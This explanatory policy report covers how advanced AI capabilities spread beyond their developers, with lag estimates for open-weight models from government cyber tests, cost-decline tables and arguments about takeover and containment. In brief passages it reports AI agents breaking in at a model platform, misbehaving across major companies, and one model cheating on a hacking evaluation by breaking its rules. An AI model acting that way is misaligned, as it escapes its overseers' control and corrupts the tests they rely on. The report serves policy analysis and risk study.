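# How advanced AI spreads beyond its developer, and what can be done about it

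## Why one well-guarded AI system does not remove the danger

In AI policy, proliferation is the spread of a capability to actors who did not have it before. Even if a company keeps its own AI system secure and well behaved, a comparable system that someone else built, copied, downloaded or stole can still harm people. How likely that is depends mostly on what an AI model consists of and what it costs to get one.

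A model is a computer program that gets its abilities from training, in which computers adjust an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the program performs well. Anyone who has the weights and the hardware to run them has the model. Compute is the computing power used to train and run models. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date, so this year's frontier model will probably be unremarkable in a year or two.

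Developers differ in how much access they give the public to their models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that grew out of the 2023 summit of governments on AI safety, describes a range of options. At one end are closed models, which the public either cannot use at all or can use only through the developer's service. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights, run them and alter them. The developer cannot recall them, and a user with some skill can train the safeguards away. Containment has the opposite aim, which is to keep a system, and access to it, under its developer's control.

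### Who else could have one

States, competing firms, and hackers who work for neither are the actors who matter here, and their budgets differ by many orders of magnitude.

A rich state could pay for a frontier model, but few have the computers needed to build one. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) placed almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in the United States as of May 2025. All of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one site that Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic in Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no publicly known large concentration of AI chips in operation. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that a count of commercial cloud facilities found AI chips in 33 countries, but hardware suited to training in only 24. Governments are trying to change this. According to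 *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a tracker from the Washington think tank CNAS, they announced more AI infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. A state that cannot build a model also has options that a company lacks, chiefly espionage.

The leading AI firms spend more than nearly anyone else can afford. *The finances of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, and the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion. Followers spend far less. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI, which spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which spent $141 million and $216 million over twelve-month periods ending in 2025. Only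 about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending went into the final training runs of the models it released. Much of the rest went into finding out what works, and a rival that learns the results can avoid part of that expense. Denain and Wu had data on only three companies, and they call the evidence that followers save money this way inconclusive.

A lone hacker who cannot train a model near the frontier can still run models that others have trained. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming chip costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the world's best from six to twelve months earlier, though it warned that small models often do better on tests than in real work. The largest open-weight models need rented servers, but running them is getting cheaper too. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Neil Thompson of MIT and colleagues, estimates that the cost of a given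 level of performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost $100 to $200 in a year and $10 to $40 in two.

### The argument in steps

Other actors can reach the same capability as the leading developer, and some of them will guard it less well. The harm from even one poorly guarded system falls on everyone, including the customers and neighbours of a developer that took every precaution.

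Few people dispute that others can catch up in general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average gap between the best open-weight and the best closed models at four months in the first part of 2026. A specific dangerous skill may spread faster or more slowly than general ability.

There is also good evidence that some developers will be careless. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of policy on open-weight models, finds large differences in safety practice between developers and between countries, and no common standard for deciding when to release an advanced model. Bengio and colleagues report that some developers have committed to protecting their weights against organised crime and disloyal staff, while others have made no public commitment. Part of the reason is that a developer bears only some of the cost of the harm its models could do, so it has less incentive to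 pay for protection than society as a whole. Someone who stole a model would have even less incentive to protect it, with no reputation to lose and no regulator to answer to.

The step about shared harm holds only for certain harms. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice hurts the people who use it, and a patient can avoid that harm by choosing a better chatbot. That choice would not protect anyone from an engineered epidemic, or from an attack on software that half the world's hospitals run. The argument is about harms of this second kind. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* notes that leading developers and the British and American government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern.

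### Two classic statements

Eliezer Yudkowsky was one of the earliest writers on the danger of AI that humans cannot control. His *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work. Point 4 predicts that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, because chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. Yudkowsky expects weaker actors to follow, with smaller and smaller shares of the world's compute. He argues that an agreement among all the powerful actors to hold back would only delay this, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide.

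In point 5 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that building a weak, safe AI is not enough. A sponge is very safe, he remarks, but building one does not stop a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later. He concludes that a safe AI must also be strong enough for a "pivotal act", a large action that prevents anyone else from building an unsafe one. *AGI Ruin* also estimates that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. It gives no derivation for these figures. They are one person's guess, and the measured gaps in general ability have so far been shorter than two years.

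In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) reach a similar conclusion through ordinary policy analysis. They reserve the term "frontier" for highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, and they list three problems in regulating them. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards on a released model can fail, and models spread, which they call the "proliferation problem". Models spread this way because using a finished model costs vastly less than making an advanced one, which took tens of millions of dollars when they wrote, so many more people can afford to misuse a model than to create it.

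Anderljung and colleagues describe several ways a capability can spread. A developer may publish the model's weights, rivals may reproduce the result, or someone may steal the model, possibly before its developer has released it to anyone. Rivals have commonly reproduced results within one to two years of an announcement. Outside researchers took about two years to produce an open equivalent of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, but users posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA language model on public websites within a week of Meta giving approved researchers access. Anderljung and colleagues caution that these cases may not be typical and that some were harmless.

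The two accounts disagree about what goes wrong. Yudkowsky fears the AI itself, regardless of who owns it or what they intend. Anderljung and colleagues worry at least as much about criminals and hostile governments using an obedient model. The danger of misuse would remain even if a developer completely solved the problem of control and told everyone how.

### The arithmetic

Suppose ten developers each have a 5% chance per year of causing a disaster, and that their fortunes are independent. The 5% is for illustration; nobody has measured the real figure. Each developer gets through the year safely with probability 0.95, so all ten do with probability 0.95^10, or about 0.60. The chance of at least one disaster is the remainder:

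1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

Suppose there are ten independent sources of risk, each with a 5% chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster that year is about 40% (1 − 0.95^10). If one developer makes itself perfectly safe, nine sources remain and the chance falls to about 37% (1 − 0.95^9). The drop is only about three percentage points because the developer's safety prevents a disaster only in years when no other source would have failed (0.05 × 0.95^9). If the odds stay the same for five years, the chance of at least one disaster is 92% with ten sources and 90% with nine.

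Assuming a perfect developer is optimistic, because a developer can also fail to contain its own system. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) describes one such failure, the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

In the same calculation, if one developer found a safety method that cut every developer's risk from 5% to 4% and shared it freely, the total risk would fall to about 34%. That is lower than if the developer had eliminated only its own risk.

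### How far the assumptions hold

All of this assumes that failures are independent, that the risks are equal, and that nobody else's AI can prevent a disaster. The table shows how the yearly figures differ when the first two assumptions change or the number of developers grows.

| Assumptions | Chance of at least one disaster | The same, once the leader is perfectly safe |
|---|---|---|
| Ten developers at 5%, independent | 40.1% | 37.0% |
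| Twenty developers at 5%, independent | 64.2% | 62.3% |
| Ten at 5%, including a 2% chance of a shared flaw that strikes all at once | 28.2% | 25.9% |
| Leader at 1%, eight others at 5%, one careless developer at 20% | 47.5% | 46.9% |
| Leader at 20%, nine others at 5% | 49.6% | 37.0% |

Failures at different AI developers are probably not independent, because developers use similar methods and sometimes each other's models. Bengio and colleagues point out that systems built on an open-weight model inherit its flaws, and that attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. The Decoder reports that METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, has documented dozens of incidents of AI agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. A common cause seems more likely than coincidence, though these incidents do not show how closely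 real disasters would cluster.

When failures cluster in the same years, the chance of at least one disaster in a given year is lower. In the extreme case, where all ten systems fail together or not at all, the yearly chance is just 5%. This offers little comfort, because a bad year then brings ten disasters at once. Even if the leader's own system were perfectly safe, the chance would still be 5%, because the other nine would still fail together. A common flaw does, however, make a shared fix more valuable.

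Developers do not all carry equal risk, and assuming they do can overstate or understate the benefit of securing the leader. If the leader is already the most careful of the ten, improving it further lowers the total risk by only half a point in the table, while bringing the careless developer down from 20% to 5% would lower it by about ten points. But the leader might be the most dangerous, because it is the first to run a model of a given strength, has nobody else's mistakes to learn from, and holds the weights most worth stealing. If its risk is 20%, making it safe would lower the total by more than twelve points. A developer therefore cannot use this arithmetic to justify neglecting its own containment.

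The last assumption, that nobody's AI can stop a disaster at somebody else's company, is the most open to challenge. By the time a slower company has a dangerous system, the leading company has a better one, and the world may have spent months using it to get ready. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued along these lines in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to *AGI Ruin*. Christiano accepts that powerful AI could well disempower humanity and that persuading everyone not to build it is a hard political problem, but rejects the need for a single pivotal act. Well-behaved systems can help in several ways, none of which has to be decisive on its own. They can speed up safety research, give sceptics convincing evidence that the danger is real, and use up the "free energy" that a rogue system would otherwise use to grow, which presumably includes things like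 unguarded computers and easy money.

The leader's defensive work lowers the overall risk substantially if it works. Suppose the leader is perfectly safe and its defensive work also stops half of the disasters that the other nine would have caused. The yearly chance of at least one disaster then drops to about 20%, compared with 37% if the leader prevents only its own disasters.

Whether half is realistic depends on the kind of attack. In computer security, Anderljung and colleagues thought AI that finds software flaws could help defenders more than attackers, provided defenders patch flaws faster than attackers exploit them. That became harder in October 2026, when a wave of critical vulnerabilities overstretched the people who respond to cyberattacks. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) sees their efforts as a sign that the system is working. For biology, Bengio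 and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage and that AI may increase it.

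## Estimating how soon others will have the same capability

A leading developer can use its head start for defence only until others catch up. Researchers measure this head start as a capability lag, the time between one group of models reaching a level of ability and another group reaching it. They usually compare closed models with open-weight ones, because releasing a model's weights makes its capabilities widely and permanently available.

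A well-funded rival can catch up much sooner than that. In April 2026 Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also completed it, succeeding in 2 of 10 attempts compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). The lags below are estimates of how long a capability takes to reach everyone, so the first developer may lose its monopoly much earlier.

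### How to measure a lag

The basic method has four steps:

1. Choose tests of the ability in question that both closed and open-weight models have taken.
2. Pick a score and find the first closed model to reach it.
3. Find the first open-weight model to reach the same score.
4. Subtract the earlier release date from the later one.

For instance, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, which set new highs on several benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reached some of the same scores, on 20 January 2025. The lag between the two releases is 130 days, or about 4.3 months. Repeating this for many scores on many benchmarks gives an average lag.

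The result depends on a good record of which models were tested on which benchmarks. If nobody ran a benchmark on the open-weight model that would have passed it first, a later model is recorded as the first to pass, and the lag looks too long.

A bigger problem is that planners want to know how long today's best closed model will stay ahead, but the subtraction works only after a follower has caught up. The average leaves out scores that no open-weight model has reached yet. If some of those scores turn out to be hard to match, a forecast based on the average will underestimate the lead.

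Single benchmarks are noisy, so Epoch AI combines many of them into one index of general ability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which the world's leading model was not significantly better. They recalculated the index on many random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up with a leading model if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. The gap between the two dates averaged four months.

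That rule favors the open-weight models. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose to six months. The choice of rule therefore matters more than the difference between this estimate and the three months Epoch AI published in October 2025. The October figure was also an average over almost three years, from January 2023, so comparing the two gives only weak evidence that the lag is growing.

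### The main estimates

Testers have measured hacking better than any other dangerous skill. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers the open-weight models GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and V4-Pro, from DeepSeek.

AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. A technical person with little security experience could usually solve the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 required ten or more years in the field. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier.

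The second test used a cyber range, a simulated computer network for measuring how well a model can carry out attacks. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has about 20 machines and involves the 32-step attack that Mythos Preview was the first to complete. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has few ranges and because a model that stalls may lack either the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

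Taking these results together, AISI estimates a lag of four to seven months. The lag had been six to ten months in its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the American counterpart of AISI. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts GLM-5.2 level with a closed model from December 2025 in general ability, but with one from February 2026 in hacking, the skill that worries governments most. GLM-5.2 was therefore six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking, a difference that Epoch AI's general index would not have shown.

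Epoch AI now has a separate index for hacking. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model on it in October 2026, GLM-5.3 (the successor to GLM-5.2), scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. That lag overlaps with AISI's range, but the two estimates are not enough to tell whether the lag in hacking was still shrinking after the summer.

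The largest estimates of the lag come from tests that developers cannot see. Across 17 benchmarks in the first half of 2026, open-weight models trailed by roughly eight to ten months on the eight private benchmarks and four to six months on the nine public ones. Some of the difference may be due to how the tests were run, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. Several of the private tests were also not fully private.

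| Ability | Models or period compared | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General, Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| General, Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) |
| General, CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |
| Mixed, nine public benchmarks | First half of 2026 | 4–6 months |
| Mixed, eight private benchmarks | First half of 2026 | 8–10 months |
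| Visual reasoning about furniture assembly, Epoch AI | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Hacking, AISI | January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| Hacking, AISI | V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, April and June 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Hacking, CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking, Barry | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

### One case: Kimi K3 and its successor

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, launched its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI tested the model between those dates. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) relies on two tests, The Last Ones and ExploitBench. ExploitBench is a set of 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. An exploit is code that uses a flaw to attack, and the model has to build the most powerful one it can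 for each flaw. The most severe outcome is "arbitrary code execution", which lets an attacker take over the target.

Kimi K3 reached that outcome on none of the 41 flaws, while the most cyber-capable models reached it on an average of 20. ExploitBench also gives credit for lesser milestones, and with those included Kimi K3 scored 32.2% against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, as Shen reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). A lag estimated from the overall score would have missed that Kimi K3 could not do the most dangerous part. One possible reason, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, is that a model trained on another model's answers learns little about hacking when filters block the answers on that subject.

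On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. But Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, and the two most reliable closed models finished it six and seven times. That difference matters less if an attacker can try again. With a 10% chance of success per attempt, 22 independent attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^22). A model with a 70% chance per attempt needs two. The extra attempts cost money, and each failure in a real network might alert someone.

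A conclusion in July that open-weight models were far from building complete exploits would have been wrong within about two months. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build them without human help, five months after Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3. However, CAISI had assessed GLM-5.3 twelve days earlier and also found it very capable at hacking for an open-weight model. In October, Epoch AI found that it could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Proliferation depends on when any developer releases the first open-weight model with the capability, and in this case that model came from a different company.

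Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and its weights in November. At launch, Moonshot said it had cut hacking data from the model, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). AISI then compared Kimi with Claude Mythos 5, a restricted-access Anthropic model from June 2026, on new ranges with better security than The Last Ones, including antivirus software on every machine. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) adds that both models had the same tools, and Mythos 5 ran with its safeguards off while Kimi ran as released.

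On the first range, a small corporate network, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the full attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close, as Martin reported in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026). Each successful attack by Kimi cost about $42.

Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, so AISI's description of them as "comparable" is the strongest claim the data support. A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. For 2 of 10, the range is about 3% to 56%.

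The lag itself depends on which dates go into the subtraction:

- From the release of Mythos 5 to the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro is about four months.
- Counting to the publication of Kimi's weights makes it five. This is the better end date for misuse, because until then Moonshot could still cut off a user.
- The start date is also open to question. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes Mythos 5 as only a modest improvement on Mythos Preview in hacking. If Mythos Preview would have done about as well on the new ranges, closed models had this ability in April and the lag is six or seven months.

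AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the lag has broadly held, a modest success for the July estimate. AISI warned in July that its figures could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring, but one open-weight model has since done so, roughly when the estimate implied it would.

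Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could break into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that Zero Energy, unlike the earlier ranges, has no attack route planted by its designers, and that its design went through a security review. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth attempt, and that an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

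Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists reasons for caution: OpenAI's safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. Even so, the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of compute, so cost will not keep this ability rare once the weights of such a model are public. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks open-weight models will probably reach the level of today's best closed models during 2027.

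### How the estimates mislead

All of these figures count from a closed model's release, but developers do not release everything they have. Epoch AI gives this as one reason its estimate may be too low. If a company uses a model internally for three months before launch and an open-weight model matches it four months after launch, the company's lead was seven months, although the public record shows four. Secrecy can also make a lead look longer than it is, because a rival company or a state may have an equally strong model that it has never announced. In that case, the capability has already spread without appearing in any benchmark.

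Developers also train towards public tests. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Opus 4.7 came out in April 2026 and GLM-5.2 in June, which would put the lag at two months at most. But on a private software test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6, released in February. It trailed Opus 4.8 by 12 points on a well-known public coding benchmark and by 19 points on CAISI's private one. The two tests use different scales, but the larger gap on the private test fits the wider difference between public and private benchmarks.

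A model may also earn points on a test without having the skill being tested. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a hacking evaluation by the security firm Irregular in which GLM-5.3 got some of its correct answers by breaking the rules. This is only partly reassuring for someone worried about misuse, since a real attacker doesn't have to follow the evaluation's rules.

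Weak elicitation has the opposite effect, making models look less capable than they are. Elicitation is the work of getting a model's best performance out of it, with better prompts, better tools or extra training. AISI did little of this for the open-weight models in its July study, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. When CAISI left out even a short formatting instruction that Z.ai recommends, GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5–10%. Criminals who download the weights can take as long as they like to find such improvements.

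The measured lag also depends on price. AISI gave every model the same limit on how much text it could process. A full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either of the Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. If each model had the same amount of money to spend instead, the open-weight models would get more attempts, and their lag would probably be shorter.

None of the ranges has human defenders. Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* notes that the December ranges also had no cloud services and no penalty for setting off alarms. These conditions make the absolute results look more worrying than they would be in a well-defended company. The effect on the lag is harder to judge. If the best closed models are also much better at staying hidden, open-weight models are further behind than the ranges suggest,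 but nobody has published a test that would settle whether they are.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue against using one fixed set of benchmarks for comparisons across several years, because each benchmark suits the models of its time. Once a test becomes easy, all models score near the top and the lag seems to vanish. On one of CAISI's mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Mythos Preview 99.5%, but on ExploitBench they scored 21% and 57%.

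Finally, ability often rises unevenly, which an average lag obscures. GPT-6 Astra almost always got through Zero Energy, which GPT-5.6 Sol never did. On Epoch AI's general index, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166 in October (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026), and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 174 in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). That eight-point gain equals the average gap between open-weight and closed models in the spring.

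Followers also advance in jumps. Their lag grows by one day each day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model, when it drops by months. A lag that averages four months can therefore be six months one week and two months the next.

### Stating a lag so that it can be checked

A usable estimate includes the capability, the test used to measure it, the start date, the event that would end the lead, and a range. "Open-weight models are about five months behind" lacks the first four, so hardly anything could prove it wrong.

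Take, for example, the capability tested by Zero Energy, which is breaking into a reviewed corporate network that has no planted route and no defenders. GPT-6 Astra could do this and was in Epoch AI's rankings by 23 October 2026, so its lead began no later than that date. The lead ends when AISI, or someone using the same range, sees any open-weight model complete the attack. Adding AISI's lag of four to seven months gives a date between late February and late May 2027. Using the lag of eight to ten months from private benchmarks extends the range to late August. The later dates deserve some weight because Zero Energy is a private test, but the hacking results so far have mostly fallen in the shorter range. All of these dates are consistent with the National Cyber Security Centre's much less precise forecast.

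If an open-weight model completes Zero Energy before late February, the estimate was too long, and any plan that relied on it needs a faster schedule. If none has done so by September 2027, the estimate was too short, provided that testers have made a serious effort to get the leading open-weight models to complete it. Failure in a quick trial with default settings would be only weak evidence that the estimate was too short.

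Two other events would call for a new estimate. First, OpenAI might disclose that it had a model this capable well before October. The start date would then move back and the true lag would be longer, but the forecast date for open-weight models need not change. Second, the leading Chinese developers might stop publishing their weights. The measured lag would then keep growing, even though their closed models might already have the same capability.

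## How rivals build the same capability themselves

A new AI capability costs the most to build when it first appears. After that, chips get cheaper, researchers find ways to train models with less computing power, and other companies work out what the first developer did. A rival can benefit from all this without obtaining the first developer's weights.

The cost of reaching a given level of performance can fall steeply. Training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). Training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of rented computing in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price.

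### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues describe the relation between spending, efficiency and performance with one formula:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on training compute. The function f_h converts that money into computing operations, and depends on the quality and price of chips. The function f_a converts the operations into the model's performance, p, and depends on the training methods. Both conversions become more efficient over time, so the same budget buys a better model each year. Between 2006 and 2021, the number of operations a dollar could buy on AI chips doubled about every two years.

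Suppose a leader spends $100 million on a training run, a follower spends $1 million, and some dangerous capability requires a $10 million run. At first only the leader has it. Then training becomes ten times more efficient. The capability now costs $1 million, so the follower can build it too, which is the access effect. But the leader's $100 million now buys what would previously have cost $1 billion, which is the performance effect. The leader therefore tends to find the next dangerous capability first, while the previous one spreads.

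This example holds both budgets fixed, but the leaders' budgets have grown very fast. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that this spending is now growing fourfold a year.

### When a lead stops mattering

A developer can widen its lead in compute without widening its lead in performance. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares a developer whose budget stays at $1,000 with one that starts at $1,000 and raises its spending 3.57-fold a year. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold, so the first developer's effective compute grows about fourfold a year and the second's about fourteenfold.

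One measure of performance is how badly a model predicts text. By one estimate, ten times more compute removes only about 30% of the error that training can still remove. The big spender's advantage on this measure therefore peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, even though its advantage in compute keeps growing. An older estimate of the returns to compute puts the peak at about ten years, so the timing is much less certain than the pattern of growth followed by decline.

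The result also depends on the metric. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proved that if a score has a ceiling, the fixed-budget developer eventually closes the gap. Without a ceiling, the gap normally lasts, unless the score grows extremely slowly (more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute).

The same improvement in a model can look small when measured by success rate and large when measured by the length of task the model can finish. A model that fails at each step 1% of the time will complete a ten-step task 90% of the time, and one that fails at each step 0.5% of the time will complete it 95% of the time. That difference hardly matters to most users. But the first model can finish tasks of up to 69 steps at least half the time, while the second can finish tasks of up to 138.

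Many dangerous capabilities are closer to the ten-step task. Once a model can reliably guide a novice through making a pathogen, or write a working exploit for a known software flaw, most of the harm is already possible, even if the leader's model could do it better. Similarly, a chess program on a cheap phone can already beat the world champion, even though the best engines keep improving.

The leading developer's advantage keeps its value where success depends on being better than an opponent. Pilz and colleagues give trading and lawsuits as examples, because a slightly better model can take most of the winnings. The same is true of some cyberattacks. Fogelson and colleagues list an attack's speed, its number of targets, and its ability to adapt to active defenders as things that may improve without limit. So the leader's advantage gives little protection to a hospital that runs unpatched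 software, but it may give much more to a bank that defends itself with the leader's newest model.

### How fast the cost falls

Suppose a training run costs $100 million, roughly the upper figure press reports gave for OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. If the compute needed for the same result falls by two-thirds each year, and the price of compute stays the same, the run costs about $11 million after two years and $1.2 million after four.

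The standard estimate was threefold a year for some time, but it comes from data up to 2023 and covers only pre-training, the first and usually longest stage of training. Later stages have produced much of the recent progress. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, reviewed the evidence in *The least understood driver of AI progress* in February 2026. Ho's best guess for all stages together is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold.

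The table applies several rates to the same $100 million run. The last column gives the time until someone with $1 million can afford it.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Cost after two years | Cost after four years | Years until it costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× (low end of Ho's range) | $25 million | $6.3 million | 6.6 |
| 3× (older standard estimate) | $11 million | $1.2 million | 4.2 |
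| 6× | $2.8 million | $77,000 | 2.6 |
| 10× (Ho's best guess) | $1 million | $10,000 | 2.0 |
| 20× | $250,000 | $625 | 1.5 |
| 50× (high end of Ho's range) | $40,000 | $16 | 1.2 |

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives the sixfold rate as its central estimate, though other reasonable choices in the analysis gave anything from no progress to fiftyfold. The twentyfold rate comes from *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (Scher, 2025), which tracked the smallest amount of training compute used to reach each of a series of capability levels, among models released between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was sixteenfold a year, and a weighted average was almost sixtyfold. Scher settled on twentyfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

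This method measures how little compute someone needs to reach a capability level that others have already reached, which is what matters for proliferation. Its results are very noisy, ranging from about twofold to 30,000-fold for single capability levels. A critic suspected that two wastefully trained models, Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, had made later ones look efficient by comparison. When Scher removed both, the average fell from 57 to 44, while the median stayed at 16. The critic withdrew that objection but still thought the method overestimated progress, partly because developers train newer models harder for the benchmarks.

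The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model outperformed the older one with about a tenth of the training compute. But it reasons at length before answering, so it costs more to run, which offsets some of the saving in training.

The $16 in the table is not a reliable estimate. The rates come from a few years of data, and there is some reason to expect smaller savings on smaller runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefit grows with the size of the run: the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and training data. In one comparison that Ho cites, the transformer's advantage over an older design was 6-fold for a tiny run and 26-fold for a run thirty times larger.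 Those experiments were far smaller than any commercial run, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

Cheaper chips make the cost fall faster. If hardware improves 1.4-fold a year, the threefold case drops to $5.7 million after two years instead of $11 million. But the table covers only the final training run. Final runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, so a follower that needed as many experiments would pay about ten times the amounts shown.

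The last column is the most useful for planning. Under Ho's range, the cost of a $100 million capability could take anywhere from 14 months to more than six years to fall to $1 million, and better arithmetic won't narrow that range. Officials who assume it will take two years should also plan for the possibility that it takes only one.

### What rivals learn from each other

A rival with money and chips still has to know what to build. Developers used to publish this. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but released almost no such details about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues concluded that new methods now spread mainly when employees change companies, and also through leaks and independent rediscovery. Rivals can also steal research ideas.

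It's unclear whether staff moves help the followers on balance. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Ho points out that researchers leave OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral, but they also move from universities and smaller companies to the leaders. OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living.

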